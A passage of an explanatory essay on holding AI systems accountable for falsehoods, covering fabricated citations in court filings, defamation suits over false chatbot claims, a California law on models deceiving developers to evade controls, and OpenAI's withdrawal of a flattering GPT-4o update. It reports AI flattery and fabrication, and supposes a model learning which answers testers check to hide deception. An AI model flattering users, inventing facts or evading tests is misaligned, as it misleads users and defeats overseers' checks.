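The recent totals may still rise, because he often learns of decisions late. His database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November but contained only 117 decisions from the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were for older decisions. Cases may not be falling everywhere. Canadian courts had identified 146 cases in 2026 by late September, compared with 104 in all of 2025.

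Errors may also be getting harder to find. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were false descriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites an American appeals court's observation that the problem is now often false quotations. A lawyer who only checks that each case exists may therefore still mislead the court.

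Nobody appears to have separated the effect of penalties on false citations from the effect of better AI tools. Courts treat similar errors very differently, so researchers could compare strict courts with lenient ones before and after the first heavy fine. Lawyers in both have access to much the same tools, so if penalties work, false citations should fall further in the strict courts.

### Can anyone make the company pay?

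A fine on a lawyer costs the AI company nothing unless the lawyer stops using its product, but a defamation suit can threaten the company directly. Krueger and Osler describe three false claims ChatGPT generated in 2023 that could have led to such a suit: that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, that an American radio host had been accused of embezzlement, and that the legal scholar Jonathan Turley had been accused of groping students on a trip to Alaska. ChatGPT cited a *Washington Post* article about Turley that didn't exist.

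The radio host, Mark Walters, sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company, partly because it warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and partly because Walters had not shown that the false answer harmed him. The journalist who received the answer had doubted it, checked it and never published it. This vigilance prevented the harm and so also made a penalty less likely. The ruling also gives companies a reason to issue warnings, which may protect them without making their answers any more accurate.

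The activist Robby Starbuck did better against Meta, whose chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. He sued in April 2025, and Meta settled in August and made him an adviser on political bias. A settlement can be costly for a company, but it sets no precedent for later victims. Starbuck sued Google over other false statements that October.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, also sued Google in 2025. It said customers had cancelled contracts because Google's AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. A business with cancelled contracts can put a figure on its loss, which Walters could not. These plaintiffs were the subjects of the false answers, unlike Moffatt, an Air Canada customer who relied on one.

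Legal duties to report AI incidents rarely cover false answers. A California law signed in September 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers one narrow kind of deception. Developers of the most powerful models have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. They would not have to report a model for inventing a court case or a criminal record.

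### Withdrawing a model

Companies sometimes act without a court order. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and praised bad ideas. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly wrong with the update. The company released it anyway because its other tests looked good and people who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of its release tests measured flattery. This is further evidence that ratings can reward flattery.

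That August, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5 that flattery was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest version of GPT-4o. This is some evidence that public embarrassment led to better answers. But the figures are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, and the new model differed in many other ways.

A company could also cancel a launch if its own tests show that the new model deceives people more often than the last one. The company then bears the cost of the delay, and the model misleads no customers. But the public may never hear about the decision, and anyone who does will have to rely mainly on the company's account of the test results.

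Withdrawing a model or cancelling its launch does not clearly punish it. Training can still reduce falsehoods, but it can only penalise those that somebody detects. If a model learns which answers testers check, training may make its deception harder to find instead of making it honest.

### What institutions catch and what they miss

Institutions can improve on gossip by putting the same questions to every system, keeping records for years, and waiting for evidence before blaming anyone. A court also hears from the accused, while the target of gossip may never learn what people are saying.

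They can also attach a warning to a falsehood that has already spread. When a judge discusses an invented case, its name enters the public record, where another lawyer might mistake the case for a real one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Lexis, a legal research service, is adding a notice to such decisions that some citations may be invalid. Readers see the warning with the claim, so they don't have to remember it. Marchal and colleagues propose technical systems for recording where information came from, which could help with AI answers outside the law.

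These successes depend on someone having a strong reason to check. An opposing lawyer wants to win, and a company that has lost contracts wants compensation. When a person asks a chatbot whether to repair or replace an old washing machine, no opponent will check the answer, and the person probably won't investigate if it is wrong. Suppose a false answer costs 100,000 people $20 each, or $2 million in total. None of them has enough at stake to hire a lawyer, and most will never know they lost anything.

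Gossip is better suited to small complaints. A neighbour can mention that the man at the garage exaggerated without proving it or calculating her loss. People could talk about chatbots this way, but they would first have to notice the error, and users who are being flattered have little reason to look for one. The flattery in the GPT-4o update was easy to notice because it was extreme and reached many people at once. If a chatbot only slightly overpraised each user's business plan, few people would complain, and each would have seen a different answer.

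To find falsehoods like these, an institution would have to examine ordinary conversations. It could ask volunteers to share theirs, but people may be least willing to share those where a false answer could hurt them most, such as conversations about health, money or marriage.
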